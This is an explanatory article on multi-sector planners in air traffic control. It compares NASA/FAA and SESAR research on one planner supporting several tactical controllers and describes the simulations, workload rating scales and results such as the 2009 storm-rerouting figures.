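# Multi-sector planners in air traffic control: NASA and SESAR research on one planner supporting several tactical controllers

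## Sector teams and the two kinds of multi-sector planner

A multi-sector planner is an air traffic controller who plans for more than one sector of airspace at the same time. The position is part of en route control, which handles aircraft between the areas around airports. Researchers in Europe and the United States have studied it since the mid-1990s, mostly in simulations with real controllers. The literature uses the name for two different jobs. Some researchers hoped the planner would let fewer people handle the same traffic, while others wanted someone to spot an overload early enough to route aircraft around it.

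### Sectors and the people who work them

An en route control centre divides its airspace into sectors, each with its own radio frequency. A sector has horizontal boundaries, a floor and a ceiling, so one sector can lie above another. Controllers give heights as flight levels, in hundreds of feet, so flight level 340 is roughly 34,000 feet. In radar-covered en route airspace, they typically keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

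Two people usually run a busy sector. The tactical controller talks to the pilots, tells them to climb, descend, turn or change speed, and is responsible for keeping aircraft separated. British and other European centres often call this person the executive controller; in the United States the term is radar controller. The planner sits alongside and works on aircraft that have not yet entered the sector. The planner agrees with neighbouring sectors how each flight will enter and leave, looks for pairs of flights that would conflict if both entered as proposed, and helps the tactical controller when traffic is heavy. At quiet times one person can do both jobs.

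The closest American position to the planner is the radar associate, or D-side, but a radar associate's role is more to assist the radar controller than to carry out a separate planning task. A recent task analysis by the research organisation MITRE for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, covers the radar controller, the radar associate and two other positions. The operations supervisor, or front-line manager, oversees the controllers of a group of sectors. The traffic management coordinator manages traffic flows through the whole centre and coordinates with other centres, but does not separate individual aircraft.

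### One flight, two sectors, three agreements

Before an aircraft crosses from one sector into the next, the two teams have to agree on its level at the boundary, and sometimes also its heading or speed. Controllers call this coordination. Procedures vary between centres, but the order of events is much the same everywhere.

Some minutes before a flight crosses the sector boundary, the first sector's planner offers it to the second sector's planner, by telephone or through the computer system, with an expected time and a proposed level. The receiving planner checks the proposal against the other traffic due at that place and time, then accepts it or asks for something else. Once they agree, the first sector's tactical controller must deliver the aircraft as agreed. As it nears the boundary, that controller hands over the radar track and gives the pilot the next sector's frequency. The pilot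 then calls the second sector's tactical controller, who takes over.

For example, a flight at flight level 340 is due to cross two sectors, West and then East, and its pilot would like to climb to 360. The planner of the sector before West offers the flight at 340. West's planner accepts, then offers it to East at 360. East's planner sees another aircraft due over the same point at 360 at nearly the same time and asks for the flight at 340 instead. West's planner agrees, so the climb has to wait. Once the other aircraft is clear, East's tactical controller lets the flight climb, and East's planner offers it to the next sector at 360.

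The flight crossed three boundaries, and each crossing needed an agreement between two planners. One of these agreements took a second round. West's planner and East's planner each took part in two agreements, and the pilot changed frequency three times. In general, a flight through *n* sectors in a row needs *n* + 1 agreements, *n* − 1 of them between sectors in that row. With dozens of flights an hour, the planner's workload seems to depend on the number of boundaries as much as on the number of aircraft.

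Neighbouring sectors often have a standing agreement that sets a fixed crossing condition for a whole class of flights. For example, all arrivals for a certain airport might cross the boundary at flight level 260. Planners then only have to discuss the exceptions. How much a planner can take on depends heavily on how much of the traffic these agreements cover.

Centres also change the number of boundaries during the day. At night one team may work West and East as a single sector, on combined frequencies; British controllers say the sectors are "bandboxed". The flight in the example would then need only two agreements, because nobody has to coordinate the crossing from one to the other. As traffic builds up, the supervisor splits the sectors again and brings in a second team. That halves the airspace each tactical controller has to watch, but it requires two more people and an agreement for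 every flight that crosses the new boundary. Splitting therefore has diminishing returns, and in very small sectors someone must arrange an aircraft's exit almost as soon as it calls in.

### Two jobs under one name

Two people can work West and East combined, four can work them split, and three can work them with a tactical controller for each sector and one planner for both. This shared planner replaces the separate planners of several tactical controllers. The team is written 1P-2T, for one planner and two tactical controllers, or 1P-nT where there may be more tactical controllers. The planner does the same kind of work as before, on the same timescale, but for a larger airspace. The shared planner no longer has to ring anyone to find out that East cannot take the flight at 360, but still has to choose a level for the crossing and make sure that both tactical controllers know it.

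The area flow planner instead changes the routes of selected aircraft 30 to 60 minutes ahead so that none of several sectors gets more traffic, or more complicated traffic, than its controllers can handle. In the example, the area flow planner might notice 45 minutes ahead that East will be overloaded and propose a route for the flight that passes north of it. Other planners then make the three agreements elsewhere, and the area flow planner may never deal with a boundary level.

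*A Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Multi-Sector Planning Operations* (Smith, Lee and colleagues, 2010) describes both kinds of multi-sector planner in American research at the time. In one, the planner worked from a remote location as a radar associate for several sectors. In the other, the planner managed the load and complexity of sectors by changing the trajectories of individual aircraft. This second role filled the gap between the tactical controller, who handles the next few minutes, and traffic management, which plans further ahead.

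European researchers made much the same division. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015), which covers a project on new ways to divide work within the sector team, distinguishes a multi-sector planner inside the team from one outside it. The outside version is called the Extended ATC (air traffic control) Planner. It too connects two layers, in this case traffic network management and sector planning, and its display showed predicted trajectories for the next two hours.

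Both kinds of planner depend on software that predicts where aircraft will be, and on tactical controllers who trust decisions made by someone else, but they have opposite effects on staffing. A shared planner replaces people who would otherwise be there, so the test is whether one person can keep up with the coordination of two or more sectors. An area flow planner, at least as first conceived, is an extra person and has to bring enough benefit to justify the post. If controllers report less work after an area flow planner joins them, we learn very little about whether one planner could do the work of two. Likewise, a successful 1P-2T team is no evidence that rerouting aircraft 45 minutes ahead is worthwhile.

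### From the 1990s to SESAR

The European work grew out of PHARE, the Programme for Harmonised Air Traffic Management Research in EUROCONTROL, which ran from 1989 to 1998. EUROCONTROL is the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates air traffic management in Europe, and its experimental centre took part in PHARE together with research centres from Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands. The programme's goal was for aircraft and ground systems to negotiate a whole trajectory, in three dimensions and time. Such a trajectory crosses many sectors, so planning one sector at a time was poorly suited to it. EUROCONTROL published a report on trajectory negotiation in a multi-sector environment in 1997 and another on multi-sector planning procedures in 1998.

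Researchers also first evaluated the Tactical Load Smoother, a display of traffic complexity, in PHARE. *Air traffic complexity as a key concept for multi-sector planning*, by Schaefer, Meckiff and colleagues, describes it as a support for multi-sector planners. Complexity here means how hard traffic is to control, which depends on more than the number of aircraft. Twenty flights in level cruise along parallel routes are easier to control than ten that climb and descend through one another. Because the tool is meant to smooth out peaks in complexity, it suits the area flow planner more than the other kind of multi-sector planner.

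American interest grew in the early 2000s, as the FAA looked for ways to modernise en route control. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton produced a concept analysis in 2004, and MITRE described future sector operations in 2005. *Study of an ATC Baseline for the Evaluation of Team Configurations* (Willems, Heiney and Sollenberger, 2005) reported an experiment at the FAA's technical center in New Jersey with thirty controllers from US en route centres. It examined the effects of giving multi-sector functions either to a radar associate or to a new airspace coordinator, a choice that resembles the later one between the shared planner and the area flow planner. In the same year, EUROCONTROL's centre in Budapest reported on a real-time simulation of a "multi executive sector", as part of a plan for joint air traffic services in central Europe.

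The FAA then sponsored a direct comparison of the two American forms, which *An Evaluation of Two Multi-Sector Planner Concepts* (Lee, Prevôt and colleagues, 2006) calls "Multi-D" and "Area Flow". The area flow planner performed better, and American research pursued that form from then on. NASA's Airspace Systems Program and the FAA funded further work, which began in 2008 at NASA's Ames Research Center in California and led to a large simulation in 2009. *A Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Multi-Sector Planning* (Smith, Prevot and colleagues, 2011) describes a later simulation of airspace in which only some aircraft can exchange digital messages with controllers.

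Europe took up the shared planner in earnest under SESAR, the Single European Sky ATM Research programme, which the European Union and EUROCONTROL co-finance. Project 4.7.8 brought together the main air navigation service providers of Britain (NATS), Spain (ENAIRE) and France (DSNA). It had three lines of work:

- "Co-ordinated boundaries" kept an explicit entry and exit level for every tactical controller's sector, and put one planner over two of them, with more to follow.
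- "Collaborative control" reduced the need for agreements at the internal boundaries, those between tactical controllers who share a planner.
- The Extended ATC Planner was the outside version, which French controllers tried in live operations.

The successor programme, SESAR 2020, took up the question of several tactical controllers under one planner in a project on what it called high-productivity team organisation. The ATM Master Plan, Europe's planning document for air traffic management, lists the project as PJ.10-01a.

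The 1P-2T team is now in operational use, though it is hard to say how widely. SESAR Joint Undertaking lists Israel, Italy, Norway, Poland, Romania and Sweden as places that have implemented it. A 2022 implementation report under the ATM Master Plan recorded no progress in two years, with work under way in one state (Ireland), plans in six more, and 13 states expected to finish by 2030. The two accounts may be compatible, because the report's progress figures cover only states that have not finished. Six finished states, one under way and six with plans would make 13, but it is a guess that the six finished states are the ones SESAR Joint Undertaking lists. Neither count shows how many hours a day a centre runs its sectors this way.

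### What V1, V2 and V3 mean

SESAR projects give each idea a maturity level. The levels come from a European method for validating operational concepts, and the first three cover research.

At V1 researchers define the concept, identify who might benefit and look for reasons it could not work. Discussion, modelling or a paper exercise can be enough. At V2 they develop procedures and prototype tools until they can tell whether the concept is feasible in operation. At V3 they test integrated prototypes in realistic conditions, usually in a full-scale simulation with qualified controllers or a live trial, to gather safety and performance evidence good enough to support a decision to build the operational system. Industrial development follows at V4. SESAR equates V3 with level 6 on the technology readiness scale common in engineering, at which a prototype has been demonstrated in a relevant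 environment.

The concepts in Project 4.7.8 all started at V1 but matured unevenly. When the project closed, SESAR Joint Undertaking put the team of one planner and two tactical controllers at V3 and the Extended ATC Planner at V2. Collaborative control was still at V1, as was one planner with more than two tactical controllers, which the project ran out of time to test. A statement about "the multi-sector planner" from this project may therefore rest on a full-scale simulation or on a week-long tabletop exercise with a map and model aeroplanes. The maturity level also doesn't measure the size of a benefit, so a concept can pass every feasibility test and still save very little.

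### The rating scales

Most of the evidence on these teams consists of controllers' ratings of their own experience, and a high rating is good on some scales but bad on others.

| Scale | What the controller rates | Range | Good end |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA in-run rating | Workload at that moment | 1 to 6 | Low |
| Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) | Workload at that moment | 1 to 5 | Around the middle |
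| Bedford | Workload, judged by spare capacity | 1 to 10 | Low |
| China Lakes | Situational awareness | 1 to 5 in the original | Low in the original |
| CARS | Acceptability of the system | 1 to 10 | High |

In NASA's 2009 simulation, controllers responded to a prompt every three minutes by rating their workload. Smith and colleagues treat ratings of 1 and 2 as low, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 and 6 as high. After each run, they also asked how acceptable the workload had been, on a scale where higher numbers were better. The two ratings are easy to confuse because both tend to fall between 2 and 5.

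ISA works in a similar way, with a prompt every few minutes and five possible answers, scored 1 to 5: under-used, relaxed, comfortable, high and excessive. A 5 is plainly bad, but a long run of 1s is also a problem, because bored controllers lose track of the traffic and a manager would ask why the position needs a person at all. Averages can mislead on both these in-run scales because they can hide the short periods of overload that matter for safety. For example, a controller who spends most of an hour at 2 and five minutes at 5 has a low mean.

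The Bedford scale comes from British research with test pilots. A few yes-or-no questions (could you complete the task, was the workload tolerable, was it satisfactory without reduction?) lead the person to a score between 1, for insignificant workload, and 10, for a task they had to abandon. The score reflects spare capacity, or how much attention the person had left for anything else. This makes it a sensible measure for a shared planner, who is likely to have trouble when a second sector needs something while the first still has the planner's attention.

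The China Lakes scale, named after a US Navy test site, applies the same approach to situational awareness, which is how well controllers know what is happening in the traffic and what will happen next. The original five-point scale runs from 1 (very good awareness) to 5 (very poor). Ten-point versions also exist, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing which version the controllers used. The scale also measures how aware controllers felt, so a controller who has unknowingly missed a conflict may still report good awareness.

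Controllers use CARS, the Controller Acceptance Rating Scale, to rate whether they could work safely with a system and how much it would need to improve. A 1 means the system is unsafe and has to change, and a 10 means it has hardly any deficiencies. The rating covers the whole set-up, so too many false alarms from the planner's software can lower the score even if the division of work between planner and tactical controllers is sound.

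## Remote assistant or area flow planner: the 2006 comparison in the United States

Kevin Corker of San José State University led the FAA's 2006 comparison of the Multi-D and area flow planners, with researchers from NASA's Ames Research Center. Lee and colleagues, who presented the results, also compared both planners with conventional teams. The FAA's technical center had published an experiment on a similar choice the year before. That experiment used more controllers and no advanced software, and its results were less encouraging.

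### Two planners and a baseline

The Multi-D planner was a remote radar associate, or D-side, for several tactical controllers. An ordinary D-side sits next to the tactical controller and can see when that person is struggling, but a remote one has to find out from a screen or a telephone call. The area flow planner evened out the traffic within an area and coordinated with the planners of neighbouring areas.

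The test area had three sectors. Corker's group tested each planner in a separate week with a different team of five people. In both weeks they also ran a baseline, in which a tactical controller and a D-side worked together as usual. The baseline teams had advanced decision support tools and automation too. Without them, a planner with new software would probably have outperformed the baseline, and nobody could have told whether the software or the planner caused the improvement.

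Each team also worked the baseline, so its results with a planner can be compared with its own baseline results. The comparison between the two planners is weaker because a different team tested each concept, and in a team of five, one unusually quick controller can affect the results.

### One planner for several sectors

Lee and colleagues concluded that both concepts were feasible and that neither seemed to harm safety or efficiency. The workload ratings supported the assumption that one planner can cover several sectors, with the work better spread across the team.

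The likely reason is that sectors are rarely all busy at once. When each sector has its own D-side, the one in a quiet sector has spare time but can't easily help the sector next door. A shared planner can help whichever tactical controller needs it. Sharing a planner spreads the work more evenly but doesn't necessarily reduce the total, and the advantage should shrink when every sector fills up together, for example when a line of thunderstorms pushes traffic into the whole area.

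Whether a shared planner saves staff depends on how the sectors would otherwise be staffed. If three sectors would each have a D-side, one shared planner saves two posts. But Willems and colleagues, in the technical center's report, describe a single controller per sector as the norm in many US centres unless the traffic is complex. If three tactical controllers would otherwise work alone, a shared planner is an extra post. The 2006 baseline had two controllers per sector, so the study supports the claim that one person can stand in for several D-sides, but it is much weaker evidence for adding a planner to sectors that normally work without a D-side.

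### Why American research chose area flow

The two planners worked more alike than their job descriptions suggested. Lee and colleagues found many similarities and only some differences between them, and both concentrated on strategic traffic management, which means making changes well before a problem arises. Smith and colleagues report that the results still led to a preference for the area flow planner, who had reduced the tactical controllers' workload.

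The similarity may help explain the preference. If a remote assistant responsible for several sectors ends up managing traffic flows anyway, it makes sense to design the job for that purpose and give the planner a working link to neighbouring planners. The Multi-D planner also had to divide their time between managing flows and assisting controllers.

Both concepts seemed workable, so the preference for area flow over Multi-D is not evidence that a shared D-side fails. SESAR's team of one planner and two tactical controllers, which resembles Multi-D more than area flow, later got much further towards operational use. The American choice probably also reflected what the FAA wanted from the position. Simulations like these can show that a planner relieves an overloaded sector, but a centre that staffs most sectors with one person would save fewer D-side positions by sharing a planner.

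### Rerouting in someone else's sector

Both planners passed a significant part of their rerouting to upstream sectors, which aircraft fly through before they reach the test area. They had little choice, because many useful route changes are no longer available by the time an aircraft enters the planner's own area. An airliner at 450 knots covers 225 nautical miles in half an hour, which is farther than most sectors are wide.

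So the plan depends on an upstream controller who gains nothing from it. That controller has to read the proposed route, check it against other traffic, pass it to the pilot and answer any questions, all to relieve a sector that may be in another part of the centre or in a different centre. The controller will probably agree if there is time to spare, but may refuse or agree too late if already busy. Bad weather can overload both sectors at once.

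Lee and colleagues recognised that later studies would have to verify whether these requests were viable. The workload figures for the test area cannot show this because they exclude work that moves upstream. If the planner saved three tactical controllers a few minutes each but gave an upstream controller ten minutes of extra work, the test area's figures would still improve.

The NASA Ames laboratory also modelled coordination poorly at the time, according to *Human-In-the-Loop Evaluation of NextGen Concepts in the Airspace Operations Laboratory* (2010) by Prevot, Lee and colleagues. It added area supervisors, traffic managers and a realistic telephone system between controllers only in 2008 and 2009. Once calls between positions worked as they do in a real centre, the researchers had to deal with coordination needs and the resulting workload, which earlier simulations had not made them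 address.

The 2006 study also had too few positions to show how several planners would share tasks, or how a planner would work with supervisors and traffic management. Smith and colleagues describe it as a sector-level study of how the planner interacts with tactical controllers. One of its more practical findings, that a planner could work away from the rest of the team, looks less secure for the same reason, because distance causes little difficulty in a simulation where coordination is easy.

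### The technical center's experiment

Willems and colleagues studied whether a multi-sector position could be useful with the equipment that centres already had. Thirty controllers, with an average of 11 years' experience, worked in ten teams of three. They had the usual radar display and paper flight strips, but no software to predict conflicts or suggest routes.

Every team handled the same block of high-altitude airspace in three ways. Two members always worked as tactical controllers for a northern and a southern sector, and the third member's role changed.

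| Set-up | Sectors | What the third controller did |
|---|---|---|
| Three tactical controllers | 3 | Ran a middle sector |
| Upstream D-side | 2 | Assisted the northern tactical controller and looked for conflicts in the next sector downstream |
| Airspace coordinator | 2 | Looked for conflicts and better routes in both sectors, and asked the tactical controllers to make the changes |

The upstream D-side was an ordinary assistant who also looked for conflicts that would happen in the next sector. On spotting one, the D-side was to have one of the aircraft moved while it was still in the northern sector. NASA proposed the airspace coordinator, a role with some precedent because American centres already use "floating" assistants who go to whichever sector needs them. The coordinator served several tactical controllers, like the later Multi-D, but spent much of the time on routes, like the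 later area flow planner.

Each team worked all three set-ups in light and heavy traffic, in 40-minute runs. The researchers defined heavy traffic as the most that a supervisor would let one controller handle without a D-side. In light traffic, a supervisor could combine two sectors under one controller.

The design kept the number of people and the amount of airspace constant, which makes it a fair test of how a supervisor should use three controllers. Few other studies of multi-sector planning offer such a test. But taking one person out of the middle sector meant dividing its airspace between the other two sectors. The northern sector grew from 114 to 178 nautical miles across, and the southern one from 99 to 177.

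### More work for the tactical controllers

The researchers found no support for their expectation that the third controller's help would make up for the larger sectors. Every three minutes the controllers rated their workload from 1 to 10 on a keypad, and after each run they filled in questionnaires. The tactical controllers reported more work in both multi-sector set-ups than when three controllers had a sector each. Experienced controllers who observed them also rated their performance lower.

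As upstream D-sides, the third controllers helped by taking over some of the northern controller's route and altitude changes. As airspace coordinators, they sent aircraft on direct routes or down to lower levels, which took some of them out of the two sectors. The tactical controllers still had more radio calls to make than in the three-sector set-up, though those in the north partly compensated by keeping each call shorter.

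The northern controllers accepted and initiated more handovers when they had a coordinator than when they had an upstream D-side. A coordinator looking for a better route 20 minutes ahead isn't available to do this routine work as each aircraft arrives. Willems and colleagues had warned before the experiment that a sector might be worse off if it lost its own assistant to a position serving several sectors.

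The two studies made different comparisons, so these ratings don't necessarily contradict the better spread of workload found in 2006. Corker's group had advanced tools and compared a shared planner with conventional pairs. The technical center had no such tools, enlarged the sectors, and compared a shared planner with an additional tactical controller. Its result suggests that, with ordinary equipment, a third controller is more useful running a sector than planning for two. The study can't separate the workload added by the larger sectors from the workload added by the planner's requests.

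### Where the planner's attention went

The third controller in each team wore an eye tracker that recorded their gaze position 60 times a second. The researchers could use these records to work out how long the controller looked at one spot and how often their gaze moved from one display to another.

When these ten people worked as tactical controllers or airspace coordinators, they took most of their information from the radar display. As upstream D-sides, they divided their attention between the radar, a text display and the paper strips. They spent more time shifting their gaze between displays, so they could take in less information, and their eyes rested on each spot more briefly. Willems and colleagues interpreted the shorter glances as a sign of reading.

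This evidence is mainly about the D-side's workplace. An eye tracker records only where controllers look, and a coordinator and a tactical controller can look at the same radar display for quite different purposes. The difference showed up in a questionnaire that asked controllers to estimate how much of their mental capacity they had given to various tasks. They reported giving more to searching for conflicts when they worked as tactical controllers, and more to searching for direct routes when they worked as coordinators. Controllers made these estimates after the event, but the computer records are consistent with them, because controllers called up flight plans more often as coordinators than in either of the other jobs. A flight plan shows where an aircraft is meant to go, which a controller needs to know to find a shorter route.

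The two groups also wanted different software. The third controllers thought a tool that suggests direct routes was as important for a coordinator as one that predicts or resolves conflicts, while the tactical controllers thought only the conflict tools were important. A display designed for one job may therefore work poorly for the other, even if both people are looking at the same aircraft.

In heavy traffic, controllers returned to short-term work, so they planned ahead less when the next wave of traffic most needed it. They made fewer route changes and looked up fewer flight plans, and the upstream D-sides in particular tended to go back to ordinary assistance. In an earlier experiment at the technical center, D-sides under pressure had usually helped the tactical controller instead of using their planning software.

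Willems and colleagues slightly favoured the airspace coordinator for this reason. They thought centres could introduce such a position with existing equipment, but that it would need decision support tools to work best.

### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found a multi-sector position feasible, and in both the job closer to managing routes did better than the one closer to assisting. The technical center's observations suggest a reason, which the 2006 results alone do not provide. An assistant responsible for several sectors has to choose between helping now and planning ahead, and tends to help, whereas a planner with no duty to assist any one sector can keep planning ahead.

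Both studies also left the planner's dependence on neighbouring sectors largely untested. In the technical center's simulation, research staff played the controllers of the surrounding sectors. The airspace coordinators called these sectors far more often than they spoke to their own tactical controllers, and they knew their requests would always be approved. Willems and colleagues admit that this may have inflated the number of calls. It may also have made the coordinator look more effective, since nobody had to bargain, wait or think of a second plan.

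### Should a planner speak to the aircraft?

An airspace coordinator who found a better route had to persuade a tactical controller to use it, and the controller then had to pass it to the pilot. Letting the planner send the instruction directly would save a step. The European PHARE programme had tried this with a multi-sector planner who sent instructions to aircraft by data link, which carries digital text messages in place of voice radio. The instructions took effect when the aircraft reached a sector boundary.

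According to Willems and colleagues, the advantage of the European method is lower workload, because it avoids extra telephone calls and tactical controllers do not have to consider and relay someone else's ideas. But the pilot then receives instructions from two people. According to the report, controllers most dread someone else controlling traffic in their sector.

The flight that wants to climb from 340 to 360 illustrates the danger. Suppose the planner finds level 360 free in East and tells the pilot to climb at once, but West's tactical controller has meanwhile cleared another aircraft to cross the same route at 350. The climb would cause a conflict in West, where the tactical controller is still responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart.

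After each run, the controllers in the technical center's study answered the same questions about two versions of the coordinator. One worked through the tactical controllers, as in the simulation, and the other could contact pilots directly. The controllers preferred the first, which they expected to be safer and more efficient, to spread the workload more evenly, and to interfere less with their own plans. However, none of them had worked with the second version, and it would have reduced their authority.

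PHARE's experience gives their caution only limited support. Its planners lost situational awareness and had cluttered displays, but neither problem comes from addressing pilots directly, and a planner who worked by telephone might have had both. Willems and colleagues also point out that the planners may not have had enough time to learn their many new tools, and question whether measures designed for a tactical controller suit someone who concentrates on aircraft up to ten minutes before they enter the area.

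A planner can also have direct access to some aircraft and not others. PHARE based this distinction on the sector boundary. In NASA's 2009 follow-up simulation, Smith and colleagues based it on time. Planners could send a new route directly to an aircraft only if the change was more than 30 minutes ahead, and other changes went through the tactical controller. At cruising speed, the aircraft will normally have left its present sector by then, so the instruction is unlikely to interfere with the current controller's work, although controllers further along the route still need to know about it.

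## Planning routes 30 to 60 minutes ahead: the 2009 NASA simulation

NASA's 2009 simulation put the area flow planner in a much larger team than the 2006 comparison had. Smith and colleagues had the planner work with a traffic management coordinator, an area supervisor and planners in neighbouring airspace, then ran the same traffic without any planners. They wanted to know whether centres needed a new position or whether existing staff could do the planning with the same software.

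The simulation covered high-altitude airspace in the central United States. The traffic management coordinator (or traffic manager) was responsible for traffic flows through all of the FAA's Kansas City Center. The area supervisor oversaw seven sectors in the center's eastern half, where the researchers took most of their measurements.

### From a red number to a new route

The planner first looks for overloads in a load table. *Multi Sector Planning Tools for Trajectory-Based Operations* (Prevot, Mainini and Brasil) describes a table with a row for each sector and a column for each 15-minute slot. Each cell normally gives the highest number of aircraft predicted to be in the sector at once. The number is green if it is below the sector's limit, yellow if it equals the limit and red if it is above it. A graph beside the table shows the same prediction minute by minute for the next hour and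 a half, so the planner can see how long a peak will last.

The simulation allowed up to 24 aircraft per sector, compared with the usual 18 for these sectors. The tactical controllers had data link and software to predict and resolve conflicts. In their overview of the laboratory, Prevot and colleagues report that these tools made the higher limit possible without overloading the controllers.

The planner can also switch the table from aircraft numbers to complexity. Prevot and Lee, in *Trajectory-Based Complexity (TBX)*, explain this value as the number of aircraft the traffic will "feel like" to the controller. They refined the calculation after 2009, and the later version has this form:

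complexity = *N* × *P* + *N*₀ × *S*

Here *N* is the predicted number of aircraft and *N*₀ is a normal number for the sector, set at 80% of its limit. *P* is the product of the adjustments for storms and sector size. *S* is a weighted sum of smaller effects, such as unusually many climbs, descents or predicted conflicts. In normal conditions *P* is 1 and *S* is 0, so complexity equals the number of aircraft. If *P* rises to 1.2 because some flights are heading for a storm, 18 aircraft count as about 22. If the number heading for the storm reaches half the sector's limit, *P* is 2 and complexity doubles.

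Prevot and Lee give an example from Kansas City with three neighbouring sectors. One has a storm over it, and another is small and full of climbing and descending aircraft. The complexity of both is about to exceed the limit. A traffic manager who looked only at aircraft numbers would worry about only the third sector, and might move some of its flights into the small one. The better plan is to keep two or three flights out of all three sectors and give two of the tactical controllers an assistant.

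After finding an overload, the planner identifies the aircraft causing it. Clicking on a cell in the table highlights those aircraft on the traffic display and dims the others. The planner can also filter the display by other criteria, such as destination or whether a flight will enter a storm in the next 30 to 90 minutes. According to Prevot and colleagues, the planning team mostly used the load-table and destination filters. Flights to the same airport often follow similar routes, so a planner can move several together.

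The planner then tries out a new route by dragging the flight's path across the screen, while the aircraft stays on its old route. The software checks the trial route for conflicts and storms, and shows new numbers in the load table for every sector the change would affect. If the change turns one red cell green but turns another red, the planner can try something else before anyone asks the pilot to turn. In the second session, the planners and the traffic manager had a tool for moving several aircraft at once, which they used 201 times for a total of 980 aircraft. They usually moved two aircraft at a time, but one group had 52.

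Next the planner has to get agreement, and can send a set of trial routes to another planner or the traffic manager, who opens them on their own screen, sees the effect on their own load table, and accepts, rejects or amends them. The area supervisor should hear about any change that affects the area's controllers before those controllers receive it. The planner sends each new route to the aircraft's tactical controller only after this coordination. The tactical controller then checks the route against nearby traffic and forwards it to the pilot.

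Rerouting just three aircraft can take the agreement of three supervisors and a controller. *A Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Flow-Based Trajectory Management in Mixed Equipage Airspace* (Smith, Prevot and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which the traffic management staff do the planner's job. The staff expect a problem in one area in 45 minutes and discuss it with that area's supervisor. They find some inbound flights that could go through a second area instead, and ask its supervisor whether that is acceptable. The flights are still in a third area, so they ask its supervisor whether the controllers there have time to make the changes. They then send three route changes to a controller, who reviews them one by one.

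### Who planned how far ahead

The researchers divided the work by time. Hwasoo Lee, in *Visual Data Comm*, gives the range for which each position was responsible.

| Position | Without planners | With planners |
|---|---|---|
| Area supervisor | Now to 30 minutes ahead | Now to 30 minutes ahead |
| Area flow planner | None | 30 to 60 minutes ahead |
| Traffic manager | 30 to 75 minutes ahead | 45 to 75 minutes ahead |

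The tactical controllers handled traffic over the next few minutes, helped by software that typically warned of conflicts up to 12 minutes ahead. The supervisor used the load table to watch the situation but did not draw new routes.

Adding planners therefore relieved the traffic manager of the period from 30 to 45 minutes ahead, which the planners were to concentrate on. Their range still overlapped with the traffic manager's from 45 to 60 minutes ahead. If a cell for 50 minutes ahead turned red, either of them could act on it, so each had to find out whether the other had already started.

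### How the simulation worked

Smith and colleagues ran two two-week sessions, each with ten participants from FAA centres. Four worked as tactical controllers, one as traffic manager and one as area supervisor. The other four were planners with experience of both supervision and traffic management. Retired controllers handled the remaining three test sectors and most of the surrounding airspace.

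Four of the eight scenarios had one and a half times the normal traffic, spread unevenly between sectors, and the other four had normal traffic with moving thunderstorms. The researchers designed all eight to be unworkable for the tactical controllers unless someone rerouted aircraft before they arrived. The team worked each scenario once with planners and once without, for a total of sixteen 75-minute runs, each with more than a thousand aircraft.

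Two of the four planners shared the seven test sectors. The third covered the western half of Kansas City's airspace and the fourth covered the neighbouring Memphis Center. The traffic manager and the supervisor had the new planning tools in every run, so better software cannot explain the difference between runs with and without planners. For the same reason, the runs without planners do not represent a present-day centre. The researchers also ran each scenario with nobody controlling the traffic, for comparison, and recorded the resulting overloads, conflicts and flights through storms.

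The researchers used the first session to improve the training and procedures, and published results only from the second. This is a reasonable way to get a complicated simulation working, but all the published figures therefore come from a single team, with one traffic manager and one supervisor.

The results may understate the value of planning far ahead, whoever does it, because each run lasted only 75 minutes. If a planner changes a route to relieve a sector 45 minutes later, the benefit appears within the run only if the planner acts in the first half hour. Most of the traffic manager's work on problems an hour ahead would have helped only after the run ended.

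### A small drop in workload

From the thirtieth minute to the end of the run, the tactical controllers rated their workload an average of 3.09 out of 6 without planners and 2.82 with them. The difference is statistically significant but small, and both averages are in the medium range. The controllers' ratings of how acceptable the workload had been, where higher is better, rose from 4.41 without planners to 4.87 with them.

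The planners sent some aircraft elsewhere in the heavy-traffic scenarios, but they must also have made the remaining traffic easier to handle, probably because more of it arrived on routes that needed no further changes. The test sectors had only slightly fewer aircraft with planners than without in those scenarios, and in one of the busy sectors workload fell a good deal although the controller had almost as many aircraft as before. In the storm scenarios, the number of aircraft hardly differed, yet workload improved by about as much as in heavy traffic.

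### Flights through storms

The best evidence for this comes from the storm scenarios. With nobody intervening, 341 aircraft would have flown into storms in the test sectors. In the runs without planners, 298 of these aircraft received a new route to one side, and 81 of those 298 (27%) still entered a storm. With planners, 289 received a new route and 51 of them (18%) still entered a storm.

The planners achieved this without increasing the number of instructions to pilots. These aircraft received 525 sideways route changes in the runs without planners and 488 in the runs with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The bigger change was in who devised the routes.

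| Who devised the route change | Without planners | Aircraft avoided storms | With planners | Aircraft avoided storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical controllers | 396 | 72% | 323 | 77% |
| Planners or traffic manager | 129 | 84% | 165 | 92% |

Routes from the planning positions succeeded more often than the tactical controllers' routes in both conditions, and the team with planners had more of these routes. The controllers' routes also succeeded slightly more often when planners were present. Smith and colleagues think this is because the controllers had less to do and could take more care. The comparison between controllers and planners is not entirely fair, though, because controllers must handle aircraft already close to a storm.

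Lee looked in detail at one storm scenario, in which 34 of the aircraft at risk entered a storm when the team had no planners, compared with 15 when it did. The number of route changes sent to aircraft was almost the same, at 412 without planners and 420 with them. But the traffic manager working without planners shared five draft plans with other positions, while the larger team that included planners shared 61. Most aircraft passed south of the storm in the run without planners, but aircraft used both sides in the run with them, because the planners had turned some north while they were still over the western half of Kansas City's airspace.

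This comparison shows well how earlier planning can help, since the northern route was only practical for aircraft that turned well in advance. It is less useful for measuring the benefit, because Lee chose the two runs for their interesting differences. They were also the second and fifth runs, so if the runs were numbered in the order they took place, the team had already seen this storm once when it worked with planners.

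### Overloads, conflicts and longer routes

In the four heavy-traffic scenarios, the researchers counted how many aircraft each sector was predicted to have above its limit. They did this every minute for five future times and added the counts across all seven sectors.

| Excess aircraft predicted | 60 min ahead | 45 min | 30 min | 15 min | 1 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody controlling | 35 | 92 | 232 | 308 | 352 |
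| Without planners | 29 | 63 | 161 | 116 | 111 |
| With planners | 12 | 47 | 92 | 48 | 45 |

It makes more sense to read down each column than across a row, because the figures in a row are not successive predictions of the same overload. For example, a prediction 60 minutes ahead, made in the twentieth minute of a run, is about traffic five minutes after the run ends.

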